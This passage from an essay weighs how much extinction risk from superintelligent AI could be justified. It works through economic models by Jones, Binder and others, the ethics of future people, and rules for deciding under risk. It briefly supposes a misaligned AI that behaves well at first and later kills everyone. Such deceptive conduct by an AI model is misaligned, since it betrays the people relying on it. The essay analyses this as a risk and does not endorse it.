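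The highest justifiable risk rises sharply when AI also helps people live longer. Jones writes that extra survival is "in the same units" as the risk of extinction, so its value isn't limited in the way the value of extra wealth is. In his model, with later years discounted at 1% a year after allowing for births, future life at the ordinary death rate is worth 50 present years. At half that death rate, it is worth 67. A 25% risk of extinction would reduce the 67 to about 50, so longer life justifies that risk by itself. At a curvature of 2 or 3, the extra wealth adds only 2 to 5 percentage points. If AI cut the death rate as far as Bostrom assumes, longer life alone would justify a risk of about 46%.

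So for people who already live like the average American, the justification for tolerating a high risk has to come mainly from medicine. Someone who expects AI to bring rapid growth but no great improvement in survival has a much weaker case for deployment, at least if the value of extra money falls as quickly with rising income as Jones thinks likely.

Giving more weight to the future lowers the limit on acceptable risk unless AI also lengthens lives, in which case it raises the limit. In the singularity case, Jones lowers the discount rate, net of births, from 1% to −0.45%. Without longer lives, the limit falls from 7.1% to 3.1% at a curvature of 2, because extinction now destroys a more valuable future. With the death rate halved, the limit rises from 30% to 91%. The 91% figure is fragile because Jones has chosen a discount rate at which the longer-lived future comes close to having infinite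 value, and a slightly lower rate would push the limit to 100%. He also holds the birth rate fixed, so fewer deaths mean a population that grows faster forever. In a simpler example, with a fixed number of births each year and no discounting, doubling everyone's lifespan justifies a risk of up to 50%.

### What a year of life is worth, and to whom

In these models, v rises with consumption, so poorer people should accept more risk than richer people. Extra money does more for them, so they have more to gain from taking the risk. At a curvature of 2, someone with half the average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 years of consumption and would accept an extinction risk of up to 4% a year for 10% growth. Someone with twice the average consumption values a year of life at 13 years of consumption and would accept at most about 0.8%.

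This works less well for the very poor. On the same curve, utility reaches zero at a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year. Below that, where a large share of humanity lives, the formula implies that living is worse than being dead. Jones notes that v arguably shouldn't fall below 1, since people would give up a year's consumption to be alive to consume. The direction of the effect is believable, but the curve is unsuitable for estimating how much risk people in the poorest countries would accept.

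The value put on a year of life also explains why a similar model gives far lower limits. *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) compares ordinary growth of 1.75% a year with growth of up to 40% in an economy that AI runs entirely. With AI growth of 30% and a discount rate of 3%, the tolerable risk of immediate extinction is 45% under logarithmic utility, 0.28% at a curvature of 1.5 and about 0.001% at a curvature of 2. (The middle figure is from the paper's table; the text gives 0.0028%.) Growiec and Prettner favour a curvature above 1, which they say fits most estimates of how individuals behave, and conclude that the world spends far too little on AI safety.

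Jones's limit at a curvature of 2 is about 5%, thousands of times higher than Growiec and Prettner's, even though his AI brings slower growth. Most of the difference comes from the starting level of consumption. Growiec and Prettner measure consumption in multiples of the minimum that keeps a person alive, and their results imply that people now consume about 47,000 times that minimum. A year of life is then worth about 430 years of consumption at a curvature of 1.5, and about 47,000 at a curvature of 2. At Jones's figure for American consumption, the second value is nearly $2 billion per year of life. Nobody makes choices that imply a value close to this, so we can learn little about real people from the smallest limits. The finding that tolerable risk drops once curvature passes 1 is more secure, since Jones also finds this with a realistic value of life.

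Growiec and Prettner also consider an AI that behaves well at first and kills everyone later. With the same growth and discount rates, a planner with logarithmic utility would accept certain extinction if it came at least 42 years after the AI took over. With a utility curvature of 1.5, the minimum delay rises to 196 years. Much of this willingness to accept extinction comes from the 3% discount rate.

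### Making the AI safer first

Jones acknowledges that his first paper leaves out safety research, and that it may be best to delay using AI until it is less dangerous. In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), he takes the arrival of AI as given and calculates how much a purely selfish population should pay to reduce the risk. If a life is worth $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's output per person in the United States. For comparison, Jones notes that Covid-19 carried a mortality risk of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output.

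His baseline is a 1% risk of extinction at the end of ten years, of which spending can remove at most half. Spending a whole year's output would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade, which lowers the risk from 1% to 0.67%. If only a fifth of the risk is removable, the best spending level falls to 5.9% of output. If people also value future generations as much as one extra generation the size of the present one, it rises to 29.5%.

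Nobody knows the true values, so Jones runs ten million simulations with different ones, including risks from 0% to 2%. The best amount to spend on reducing the risk averages 8.1% of output. In a third of the runs it is zero, because the risk is tiny or money does little to reduce it. So the case for spending depends on safety research working reasonably well. If it does, a developer who accepts a 4% risk for the sake of growth, without first paying to reduce it, is not maximising expected value.

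The first paper's results are sensitive to its estimate of average American consumption. The second paper puts this figure at $56,000 instead of $40,000, which would lower v from about 6 to 4.5. With logarithmic utility, the AI with a 2% yearly risk would then be worth running for about five years, at a total risk of about 10%, whereas under the original estimate society should never switch it on.

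Damon Binder's 2021 model deals with delay directly. The benefit there is protection from other dangers, such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics or somebody else's malicious AI. Humanity faces a constant yearly chance λ of extinction from these causes. A successful superintelligence removes it, a failed one kills everyone, and the only aim is to maximise the chance of ending up safe. If the chance of failure shrinks at a rate r each year, it is best to wait until that chance has fallen to

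λ/(λ + r).

If the danger from AI falls by 10% a year, the limit is about 1% with a background risk of 0.1% a year and about 3% with a background risk of 0.3%. Binder was surprised at how easily a gamble of a few percent could be rational for humanity.

Gan (2026) notes in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* that Binder and Bostrom both weigh the safety gained by waiting against the exposure that waiting brings. Their answers differ mainly because they count different deaths as the harm of waiting. Bostrom counts the deaths of individuals, who die often enough that his formula can favour launching at a 32% risk. Binder's planner counts the extinction of humanity, which is far less likely in a given year than an average person's death, so the planner can wait much longer. Binder adds that a selfish actor, such as a government that fears being destroyed in a war, would deploy sooner than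 is best for everyone. Suppose humanity should wait until the risk falls to 1%, while that government would accept 9%. If a published safety technique then cut the risk from 12% to 8%, the government would deploy, and humanity would face an 8% risk that it might otherwise have avoided.

Both formulas depend on how fast safety research reduces the risk, which nobody has measured. Gan asks what a regulator could still guarantee without knowing this rate. He takes his numbers from the forecasters at the AI Futures Project, who in a worked example put the risk of catastrophe at 75% over an 18-month rush from AI that automates software engineering to AI that outperforms top human experts. The regulator wants to keep the risk to about 1% a month and delay development by no more than a year. It can do both only if safety research is at least 57% as productive as those forecasts imply. If research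 is somewhat more productive than that, a lab could put all its computing power into safety first and then resume development, which would bring the total risk down to 8%. If productivity is below 57%, the regulator has to exceed one of its two limits.

### One planner, shared gains

Jones's models also assume that when AI goes wrong it kills everyone. *Some economics of artificial superintelligence (2025)* objects that this leaves out the possibility that a misaligned AI would have reasons to help people. If it would, a higher chance of misalignment is tolerable, as in Bostrom's model.

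A bigger assumption is that one planner decides for everyone. Growiec and Prettner expect the decision to be made by a handful of political leaders and company heads whose careers suggest an unusually low aversion to this kind of risk. These leaders may also feel that their rivals leave them no choice. In January 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic both said they would favour a pause if every competitor paused too.

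*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two such firms. Even if its rival stands still, a firm keeps going as long as another year raises its profits by a larger percentage than the yearly risk of disaster. If profits grew by 10% a year, it would stop only when the risk reached 10% a year, whereas Jones's planner would stop at 1.7% or below. The planner's limit is lower because it counts a lost year as six years of consumption, while the firm counts it as one year of profit. This result assumes that each firm can see immediately when the other stops. If the delay is too long, both may keep racing until disaster is certain.

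Racing can greatly increase the risk. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing labs take 18 months over the final stage of development, with a 75% risk of catastrophe. If they coordinated to maximise the value of their own industry, they would take 69 months and the risk would fall to 6%. If they could delay by no more than a year, it would be 47%. The 75% is not a forecast, because the calculation starts from assumptions about how the labs behave when racing, but the gap shows how much danger competition could add even among firms that care only about their own profits. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find that in a large enough market, firms will race to build AGI even when doing so has a negative expected value for them. A company's decision to go ahead is therefore not good evidence that even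 the company expects to gain overall.

Jones also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10% of the population, because each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases. He notes that many people would consider extinction worse, and doing so would lower the limits.

Finally, everyone in his models gets the same growth. Suppose instead that half the population got the faster growth and the other half got none, while everyone still faced the same risk. With 10% growth and a 1% yearly risk, the average gain from running the AI for the first year would fall from 10% of consumption to 5%, while the expected loss of life would still be equivalent to losing 6% of consumption. Under logarithmic utility, the AI would then not be worth running at all, whereas it was worth running for 40 years when everyone got the growth.

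## Counting people who do not yet exist

In the worked case, launching the AI now has a 50% risk of killing everyone, and that risk falls by 5% for each year of waiting. Under Bostrom's formula, the best wait is 8.8 years. Binder's rule also maximises expected value, but it counts only humanity's survival. Under that rule, if other dangers carry a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction, the best wait is 64 years, and the AI risk at launch is about 2%. If they carry a 0.3% yearly risk, the best wait is 43 years, and the AI risk is about 6%.

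Bostrom's formula is based on the person-affecting view, so it leaves out anyone whose existence depends on the choice. On the impersonal view, their lives count too. Suppose a couple could have a child who would be happy. The child's happiness is a reason to have the child on the impersonal view, but on the person-affecting view only the effects on the couple and other existing people matter.

### The case for each view, and the trouble with it

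The main argument for the person-affecting view is that an outcome can be worse only if it is worse for somebody. A woman who dies at thirty loses the rest of her life, but when someone is never conceived, there is nobody to suffer a loss. Hardly anyone grieves for the children who might have been born.

The main difficulty for the person-affecting view is the non-identity problem, which the philosopher Derek Parfit did most to make known. In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, he imagines a technician who is too lazy to check a tank of buried nuclear waste. Two centuries later the tank leaks, killing and injuring thousands. The same people would have been born whether or not he checked it, so he has plainly harmed them. Now suppose a government's careless energy policy causes the same leak. Over two centuries the policy also changes where people live and whom they marry, so none of the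 victims would have existed without it. If their lives were worth living until the leak, the policy wasn't worse for them than never existing. Most of us think the government acted as badly as the technician, and the person-affecting view can't easily explain why.

The problem also arises with AI. In Bostrom's model, only 22% of the people now alive would still be alive after 60 years. If a launch then killed everyone, most of the dead would be people born during the wait, and most of those would not have existed if the launch had come earlier. Someone who takes the person-affecting view and chooses a launch date today therefore counts neither their deaths nor the long lives they would gain if the launch went well. Someone repeating the calculation in year 59 would count both in full.

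The impersonal view avoids this by comparing how well people's lives go in each outcome, whoever those people are, so the leak is equally bad in both stories. But if an extra happy life is as valuable as a life saved, people who could raise happy children and choose not to are passing up an enormous good, yet few of us think they have done anything wrong.

Parfit (1984) describes a related difficulty in *Reasons and Persons*. The argument starts with ten billion people who have excellent lives, at a level of 100 (the numbers are only for illustration). Adding ten billion others who never meet them and whose lives are worth living, at 40, leaves nobody worse off, so it doesn't seem to make things worse. Moving everyone to 80 then looks like an improvement, because the second group gains more than the first loses. So twenty billion people at 80 must be no worse than ten billion at 100. Anyone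 who thinks the added lives make things better can repeat these steps until the best outcome is a vast population of people whose lives are barely worth living. Parfit calls this the Repugnant Conclusion. Judging outcomes by average happiness avoids it, but can rank a world of one or two blissful people above a world of billions who are slightly less happy. Kitcher presents both difficulties in *Parfit's Puzzle*.

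One possible reply is that people aren't always obliged to bring about a better outcome, so they could value extra happy lives without having a duty to create them. Adams (1989) strongly disagreed with the case for a more impersonal ethics in Parfit's book and argued that some of the book's paradoxes about the further future have solutions Parfit did not consider.

### Ten million years for one percentage point

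Whether to count people who do not yet exist matters greatly because so many people might one day live. Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, supposes that about 10 billion people could live around an average star. The local supercluster of galaxies has about 10 trillion stars, so it could hold 10^23 people. Each second of delay in settling it would then mean the loss of more than ten trillion potential lives. If computer simulations of people count, his estimate of the loss rises to about 10^29 lives a second.

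These numbers look like an argument for developing technology as fast as possible. Bostrom concludes that anyone who wants as many worthwhile lives as possible should put safety first instead. Galaxies last for billions of years. If humanity's future would last a billion years, an extra 1% chance of having that future is worth ten million years of it. That is roughly how he gets his best-known figure: cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. (Existential risk covers extinction and anything else that would permanently and drastically limit what intelligent life from Earth could become.)

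Ten million years is the longest delay that would be worthwhile, but the delay would not need to be nearly that long if research made steady progress. If a 50% risk fell by 5% of its remaining level each year, then after about 330 years another year of research would reduce the risk by too little to justify losing one year of a billion-year future.

The figure also depends on giving distant lives the same weight as present ones. Discounting all future welfare at 3% a year would shrink the ten million years to about four months, even if the future were otherwise certain. Bostrom notes that utilitarians commonly think such discounting is inappropriate for moral goods. Giving equal weight to future people's lives is easier to defend than giving equal weight to every year of one's own life, since it is hard to see why a child's death should matter less because it happens in a later century.

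The 2003 paper also considers a person-affecting view, on which humanity's survival is not enough because the people now alive must also live long enough to benefit. Bostrom wrote that someone with this view should put more emphasis on speed, and balance the risk of dying of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that destroys the species. His 2026 models add numbers to this argument.

### A billion deaths and everyone's death

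At the end of *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit compares three outcomes, each worse than the last: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's population, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He thinks the difference between the two wars is far greater than the difference between peace and the first war, because the survivors of the first war could rebuild and humanity might then last for an extremely long time. He expects most people to disagree. Matthew Rendall quotes an estimate that the second war would be roughly a million times worse, measured by the number of people who would never live.

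The same reasoning applies when comparing an AI that kills a billion people with one that kills everyone. If only the deaths count, the second is about eight times as bad. Haggstrom quotes a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point at 100 million lives or more. That implies an expected future of at least 10^16 lives, which would make extinction about ten million times as bad as killing a billion people. A one-in-ten-million chance of extinction would then be as bad as the certain death of a billion. On the impersonal view, the two disasters differ in kind because human history continues after the first and ends with the second. Yudkowsky and Soares set the same limit on both in their bar for a safe AGI.

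People who hold the person-affecting view think the gap is far smaller, since people who never come to exist lose nothing. Others may distrust a scale on which a billion deaths looks small. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) acknowledges that world wars and great epidemics are tragic for the people immediately affected, but calls them "mere ripples" from the perspective of humankind as a whole. The impersonal view doesn't have to treat a billion deaths so lightly, though, because a disaster on that scale could cause wars or the collapse of governments. If it raised the later chance of extinction by even one in ten million, it would be twice as bad on the figures above.

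Most people don't seem to share Parfit's judgement at first. Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, surveyed 2,507 people in Britain and the United States. Participants thought humanity should prevent extinction, but most did not find it uniquely bad compared with a near-extinction from which people could recover. More of them judged it uniquely bad when prompted to consider the long-term consequences, or when extinction meant losing a utopian future. The researchers conclude that people focus on the immediate death and suffering. This doesn't show that Parfit is right, but it weakens any appeal to common sense against him, since many people's answers change once they consider the future that extinction would prevent.

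### What the later future has to be worth

Someone who gives future people some weight but doubts the astronomical numbers can ask how valuable the future must be to justify a longer wait. The table compares two launch dates in Bostrom's worked example.

| | Launch after 8.8 years | Launch after 60 years |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that the launch kills everyone | 32% | 2.3% |
| Chance that a person now alive lives to see it | 80% | 22% |
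| Expected life-years for each person now alive | 774 | 336 |

If the launch waits for the later date, each person now alive loses about 437 life-years, but humanity is about 29.5 percentage points more likely to survive the launch. Dividing 437 by 0.295 gives about 1,480, so waiting is better if the lives of everyone not yet born are worth more than about 1,480 life-years for each person now alive. This calculation uses Bostrom's formula, but Bostrom did not do it himself. It compares only two dates, so it doesn't show that 60 years is the best wait.

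A population the size of today's would reach that level in another 1,480 years, and Bostrom's supercluster civilisation of 10^23 people would reach it in about four thousandths of a second. If 10^16 future people would each live for 80 years, waiting would be better even if each of their life-years had only 1/60,000 of the weight of a life-year for someone alive today.

All this assumes that future lives would be good, and that a misaligned AI would leave nothing valuable behind. The second assumption is open to dispute, because the impersonal view doesn't count only human lives. If an AI killed everyone and then built a civilisation half as valuable as the one humanity would have built, the break-even point would double to about 2,960 life-years.

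### The future as a reason to hurry

A vast future can also be a reason to launch sooner, because every year without superintelligence leaves that future exposed to the other dangers in Binder's model, such as nuclear war. Bostrom adds that a pause could become a permanent ban, in which case nobody would ever get the benefits.

These dangers would have to be large to outweigh the safety gained by waiting. In the case above, humanity has a 68% chance of surviving the earlier launch and a 98% chance of surviving the later one. The earlier launch gives humanity a better chance of survival only if something else has more than about a 30% chance of wiping it out during the extra 51 years, or about 0.7% a year. The higher of Binder's two background risks is 0.3% a year, which adds up to 14% over that period. At that rate, humanity is still more likely to survive if it waits, although the break-even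 value of the future rises to about 3,100 life-years per person now alive.

A permanent ban would also be less bad than extinction, as long as life without superintelligence has some value. If that life were half as valuable as life with superintelligence, the chance of a permanent ban would have to be about 62% to cancel the benefit of waiting. I doubt a pause is that likely to become permanent, since a later government could end it. But Bostrom is right that a tightly enforced global ban would leave nowhere for development to continue.

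People who wait can usually still launch later, and a few decades are a tiny part of a future lasting millions of years. But delay helps only if it makes the launch safer. Suppose research reduced the risk from AI by just 0.1% a year, while other dangers carried a 0.3% yearly risk of extinction. Under Binder's rule, someone who cared only about humanity's long-run survival should launch immediately at any risk from AI up to 75%. So someone who wants to hurry for the sake of future generations has to argue that safety research is nearly useless or that other dangers are very large.

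### Does the viewpoint decide the answer?

One reader of Bostrom's 2026 paper complained that its moral assumptions settle the result in advance. The reader argued that if humanity should gamble as much as necessary on making the present generation immortal, and only AI can do that, then it should obviously gamble on AI. Haggstrom, who cares about future generations, makes the related complaint that the analysis leaves this preference out.

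Bostrom replied that his earlier papers had worked out the consequences of the impersonal view in the same way. He thought that view was even further from how governments decide, since voters give little weight to people who might exist thousands of years from now, or even to people in other countries. The critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that practically any politician would call it a catastrophe if everyone became infertile, even if they all lived happily until they died.

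The critic seems right about this, and the choice of viewpoint accounts for most of the gap between 8.8 years and 60. Even on the person-affecting view, though, an AI that could not extend or improve lives would not be worth a large risk. The impersonal view also has critics as a guide to policy. Haggstrom wrote in 2016 that he would feel extremely uneasy if politicians took Bostrom's 2013 figure literally, and he now says the same about the 2026 paper, more strongly.

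A person-affecting view can also give the future some weight indirectly, by counting what people now alive want for their descendants. How much they must care about humanity's survival to prefer a longer wait depends on how patient they are about their own lives. If they value every year equally, they would have to care about humanity's survival slightly more than about a 1,400-year life of their own to prefer the 60-year wait to the 8.8-year one. If they discount their own future at 3% a year, their best launch date is after 15.3 years, and they lose the equivalent of only 2.5 present years by waiting until year 60. They would then prefer to wait if they would give up about two-thirds of the value of their ordinary remaining life to guarantee that humanity went on. Some parents would probably make that sacrifice for their own children, but fewer people would make it for strangers born centuries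 from now.

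## Is maximising expected value the right rule when the loss cannot be undone?

The launch dates and risk limits in these models come from picking the option with the highest expected value. Insurers can use this rule because a company that loses money on one policy goes on to sell others. Humanity gets no further chances after extinction, so the rule needs a defence that doesn't depend on repeated chances.

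### The case for the rule

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* discusses two kinds of argument for the rule: theorems about consistent preferences, and arguments about what happens in the long run. The best-known theorem dates from the 1940s. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern considered a person whose preferences among gambles meet four conditions, or axioms:

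- Completeness: given any two gambles, the person prefers one of them or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, they prefer A to C.
- Continuity: if they prefer A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to them as B.
- Independence: if they prefer A to B, they also prefer a lottery ticket that might win A to an otherwise identical ticket that might win B.

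Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if they assigned each outcome a number, called its utility, and maximised expected utility, which is expected value measured on that scale.

Continuity rules out the popular position that no chance of extinction is worth accepting for a better life. Someone who prefers a wonderful life to an ordinary one, and an ordinary one to extinction, must accept some chance of extinction in exchange for the wonderful life, even if it is only one in a trillion. But a person could give 1,400 years of life only slightly more utility than 40 years, refuse any large risk to gain the extra years, and still satisfy all four axioms. As Joe Carlsmith argues in *on expected utility*, maximising expected utility keeps people's choices consistent, but they have to decide for themselves what is worth a risk. So the theorem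 supports maximising expected life-years, as Bostrom's basic model does, only if every year is equally valuable.

Independence is the most disputed of the four. Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, sets out a counterexample by the economist Maurice Allais. People tend to prefer a certain $1 million to a gamble with an 89% chance of $1 million, a 10% chance of $5 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Yet they tend to prefer a 10% chance of $5 million to an 11% chance of $1 million. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, the first preference implies that $5 million has less than 1.1 times the utility of $1 million, and the second implies that it has more, so no set of utilities fits both. Either these people are making a mistake, or certainty matters to them in a way that expected utility leaves out.

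In 1955 John Harsanyi extended the argument from individuals to groups. Suppose that a planner and everyone affected by the planner's choice have preferences that meet the axioms, and that they all agree on the probabilities. Suppose also that the planner prefers an option whenever everyone affected prefers it, and is indifferent whenever they all are. Harsanyi proved that the planner must then rank options by a weighted sum of people's utilities. With equal weights, that means maximising total expected utility.

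Under the theorem, the planner cannot be more cautious than the people affected. If each of the 8.2 billion people alive would accept a 10% risk of death for the benefits an AI might bring, the planner must accept a 10% risk that they all die together. But the theorem assumes a fixed population, so it doesn't settle how to count people whose existence depends on the choice.

The long-run argument relies on the law of large numbers, not on axioms. A comment under *On Expected Utility, Part 1: Skyscrapers and Madmen* uses that law to explain why someone who expects to face the same choice an extremely large number of times should pick the option with the highest average payoff. Suppose an insurer charges $120 for a policy with a 1% chance of a $10,000 claim. It may lose $9,880 on any one policy, but if it sells a million of them to people whose risks are independent, it will almost certainly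 make close to $20 million.

This argument fails when a single loss ends the series, because later gains can't make up for it. A defender of the rule then has to justify the risky choice as a one-off. Carlsmith tries to do this with a choice between saving one life for certain and having a 1% chance of saving 1,000. The risky option will almost certainly save nobody. But suppose the same 1,000 people are in danger either way, and the safe option would save one of them at random. The risky option then raises each person's chance of survival from 0.1% to 1%, so all of them have reason to want it. That seems a good argument for applying the rule to a one-off choice with irreversible deaths, as long as everyone shares the benefits and the danger equally.

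### Betting the world at 51%

In January 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen described a harder case to Sam Bankman-Fried, who was then a cryptocurrency billionaire and a major donor to effective altruism, a movement that aims to do as much good as possible with available resources. In Cowen's game, there is a 51% chance that a second Earth appears elsewhere and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether Bankman-Fried would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing.

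In the 2022 Conversations with Tyler episode *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism (Ep. 145)*, Tyler Cowen asked Bankman-Fried whether he would play a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance of everything disappearing. Bankman-Fried didn't object to playing, but he wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since otherwise people from the first might have colonised the second anyway. He also said he felt very strongly that a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare.

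If two Earths are worth twice as much as one, a round multiplies expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02. After ten rounds,

expected value = 1.02^10 = 1.22, and the chance that anything survives = 0.51^10 = 0.12%.

So ten rounds raise expected value by 22%, but the chance that anything survives is about 1 in 840, in which case there are 1,024 Earths. After 100 rounds, expected value is about seven times its starting value, and the chance of survival is about 6 in 10^30.

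Each extra round raises expected value by 2%, so someone who applies the rule before every round never stops and is certain to lose everything. Following the rule at every step therefore guarantees the worst possible result, which seems a more serious problem than an odd answer about one bet. When Cowen suggested that repeated play would lead to non-existence, Bankman-Fried replied that it might lead to "an enormously valuable existence" instead.

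Two years later, when sentencing Bankman-Fried for fraud, Judge Lewis Kaplan described him as "willing to flip a coin as to the continued existence of life on earth" (quoted in Cowen, 2024, *Be careful what you announce about your expected value maximization*). We can infer little from the fraud about whether his answer was right.

*flipping out the cosmic coinflip thought experiment is bad* defends the answer, though its author has a low opinion of Bankman-Fried's attitude to risk. It argues that people don't grasp what doubling everything they value means. If someone feels that a second Earth would add less than the first, then two Earths are not twice as valuable to them, and they are right to refuse the coinflip.

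The axioms support this reply. On the von Neumann–Morgenstern scale, with the loss of everything at zero, an outcome has twice the utility of the present world only if the person would trade the present world for a 50% chance of it. Someone who refuses a 51% chance can't think the outcome twice as good on this scale. In Cowen's bet, the second Earth must add at least 96% of the first one's value to make a single round worthwhile, and probably few people value a duplicate that highly. If the value of extra Earths has a ceiling, a player who follows the rule will stop at some point.

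Launching a superintelligence differs from Cowen's game because a successful launch is supposed to end the series by stopping anyone else from building a dangerous system. If a launch doesn't do this, the world still faces the next one. Häggström (2025) worries in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a company might accept a 2% risk for one model and then accept it again for each successor, while its rivals do the same. After 35 such releases, humanity would be more likely to be extinct than alive.

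### What the Kelly criterion adds

Gamblers have a well-known answer to the danger of ruin. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction of their money people should stake if they want it to grow as fast as possible over many bets. For a bet that wins with probability p and pays b times the stake, the fraction is

f = p − (1 − p)/b.

If each bet has a 51% chance of doubling the stake, Kelly's fraction, f, is 2%. Someone who bets 2% of their money each time will typically have about seven times as much after 10,000 rounds, while someone who bets everything will almost certainly be broke within ten. According to *Extreme risk neutrality isn't always wrong*, stakes of between a fifth and a half of Kelly's fraction seem to suit most people in practice, and attitudes to risk are a preference like any other.

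Kelly's formula maximises the long-run growth of a bettor's money over many bets, and a bettor who follows it never stakes everything on a bet that might lose. People often cite it for that reason as an argument against gambling with the world. But someone who values every extra pound equally still maximises expected value by staking everything on each favourable bet, however likely they are to end up with nothing.

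The formula also assumes that the gambler can choose how much to stake. In Bostrom's launch-or-never model, success adds 34 times as many years as failure takes away. With a 50% chance of success, the Kelly stake would be 48.5%, but nobody can limit the danger of launching a superintelligence to 48.5% of humanity.

Some people apply Kelly's rule to single bets by assuming logarithmic utility, which gives the same stakes. On that scale, losing everything is infinitely bad, so a one-in-10^30 chance of extinction would outweigh any finite benefit, and ordinary life would be impossible to justify. Kelly's work therefore can't determine how large a risk to take in a single launch. It does support splitting one large gamble into smaller ones where possible, for example by testing weaker systems first, when people could still recover from a failure.

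### Giving bad outcomes more weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak has proposed a rule that does apply to single choices. *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction* (Pettigrew 2022) illustrates it with a birdwatcher named Sheila. She can visit a reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or one where she has a 50% chance of seeing 100 and a 50% chance of seeing none. Each new species gives her the same pleasure, however many she has already seen, so the risky reserve has the higher expected utility, 50 against 49. Yet it seems reasonable for her to choose the safe one, and diminishing returns can't explain why.

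Buchak's explanation is that Sheila gives more weight to how things go in the worse cases. To calculate risk-weighted expected utility, we list the outcomes from worst to best, start with the utility of the worst, and add each improvement multiplied by a weight. The weight depends on the chance of doing at least that well:

REU = u₁ + r(p₂ + … + pₙ)(u₂ − u₁) + … + r(pₙ)(uₙ − uₙ₋₁).

The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(p) = p, the rule is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², a 50% chance of an improvement gets a weight of only 25%, so the risky reserve scores 25 for Sheila and she chooses the safe one. The same weighting is consistent with both of the usual choices in Allais's example, provided that $5 million is worth between about 1.2 and 3 times as much as $1 million. It also rules out Cowen's bet, which would be acceptable only if the chance of winning were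 at least 71%.

In Bostrom's launch-or-never model, launching with a risk x of killing everyone is now worthwhile when

(1 − x)² × 1,400 > 40,

which means that x must be below about 83%, down from 97%. Mogensen reports that Buchak thinks it reasonable to care up to about five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, which makes r(0.5) equal to 1/6. The last row of the table uses a power curve that passes through that point. All the figures apply the weighting to average years of life across the population.

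| Weighting | Limit if all years count equally | Limit if future years are discounted at 3% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value, r(p) = p | 97% | 44% |
| r(p) = p² | 83% | 25% |
| Near the most cautious that Buchak thinks reasonable | 75% | 20% |

So this kind of risk aversion does not by itself defeat the argument for deployment. Someone who values every year equally, and is almost as risk-averse as Buchak considers reasonable, would still accept a 75% risk of extinction for a 1,400-year life. Discounting future years makes far more difference. The last row matters most for a developer, because Buchak holds that people who choose for someone else without knowing that person's attitude to risk should use the most cautious reasonable attitude. Pettigrew finds this rule too strict, since it would apply even if only one person in a million were that cautious.

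### Whose risk is it?

When the decision affects many people, we also have to decide what to apply the weighting to. In Bostrom's worked case, where a 50% risk falls by 5% a year, the best delay was 8.8 years. If a planner with r(p) = p² applies the weighting to the population's average years of life, the best delay becomes 19 years, with a 19% risk at launch. If the planner instead applies it to each person's own prospects, the best delay is 9.1 years, with a 31% risk at launch.

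The answers differ because deaths from old age are predictable for a large population but uncertain for each person in it. To a planner who looks only at the average, waiting seems to carry little risk and launching a lot. For an individual, both carry a risk of death. Almost all of the value in the model comes from living to see a successful launch, so any reasonable weighting favours the date that makes this most likely.

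Mogensen argues that anyone who is cautious out of respect for other people's attitudes should look at each person's own prospects. The planner who waits 19 years overrides what everyone in the model wants for themselves, on the figures above. This conflict can't arise under Harsanyi's assumptions, where the planner and the people affected all maximise expected utility with the same probabilities. Pettigrew replies that a planner who wants the best total outcome needs other people's agreement only about how cautious to be, and may then apply that level of caution to the total. This position is coherent but would be hard to explain to people who all wanted the earlier date.

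In *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024) doubt that planners should adopt other people's attitudes to risk at all. They also point out that doing so becomes unworkable when a choice affects who will exist. They imagine someone deciding when to have a child. A child born now would have an equal chance of a very happy or a very unhappy life, and would grow up cautious. A different child, born later, would be sure of a satisfactory life but would grow up to love risk. The parent should wait according to the cautious child's attitude to risk but not according to the bold child's, so whichever child is born, the parent turns out to have made the wrong choice.

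### When caution favours extinction

Pettigrew argues that a risk-averse person may try less hard to prevent extinction, because humanity might survive and have a terrible future. In his example, a long happy future has a one-in-a-million chance and contains 10^19 good years of life. A long miserable future is exactly as bad as the happy one is good, but has only a one-in-a-billion chance. Most of the remaining probability goes to a future of middling value, and there is a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction within a century.

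Pettigrew imagines a donor choosing between the Happy Future Fund, which makes humanity more likely to survive, and the Quiet End Foundation, which makes a painless end for humanity more likely. Pettigrew assumes that the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of a happy future three times as much as it raises the chance of a miserable one. A donor who maximises expected value should then clearly support the Happy Future Fund.

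Now suppose the donor uses Buchak's rule with r(p) = p^1.5. This is fairly mild, since Sheila would swap a 50% chance of 100 species for a guarantee of 36. The weight on the happy future drops from one in a million to one in a billion, while the weight on the miserable future rises to about 1.5 in a billion. The two futures are equally extreme, so avoiding the miserable one now matters more, and the donor should support the Quiet End Foundation.

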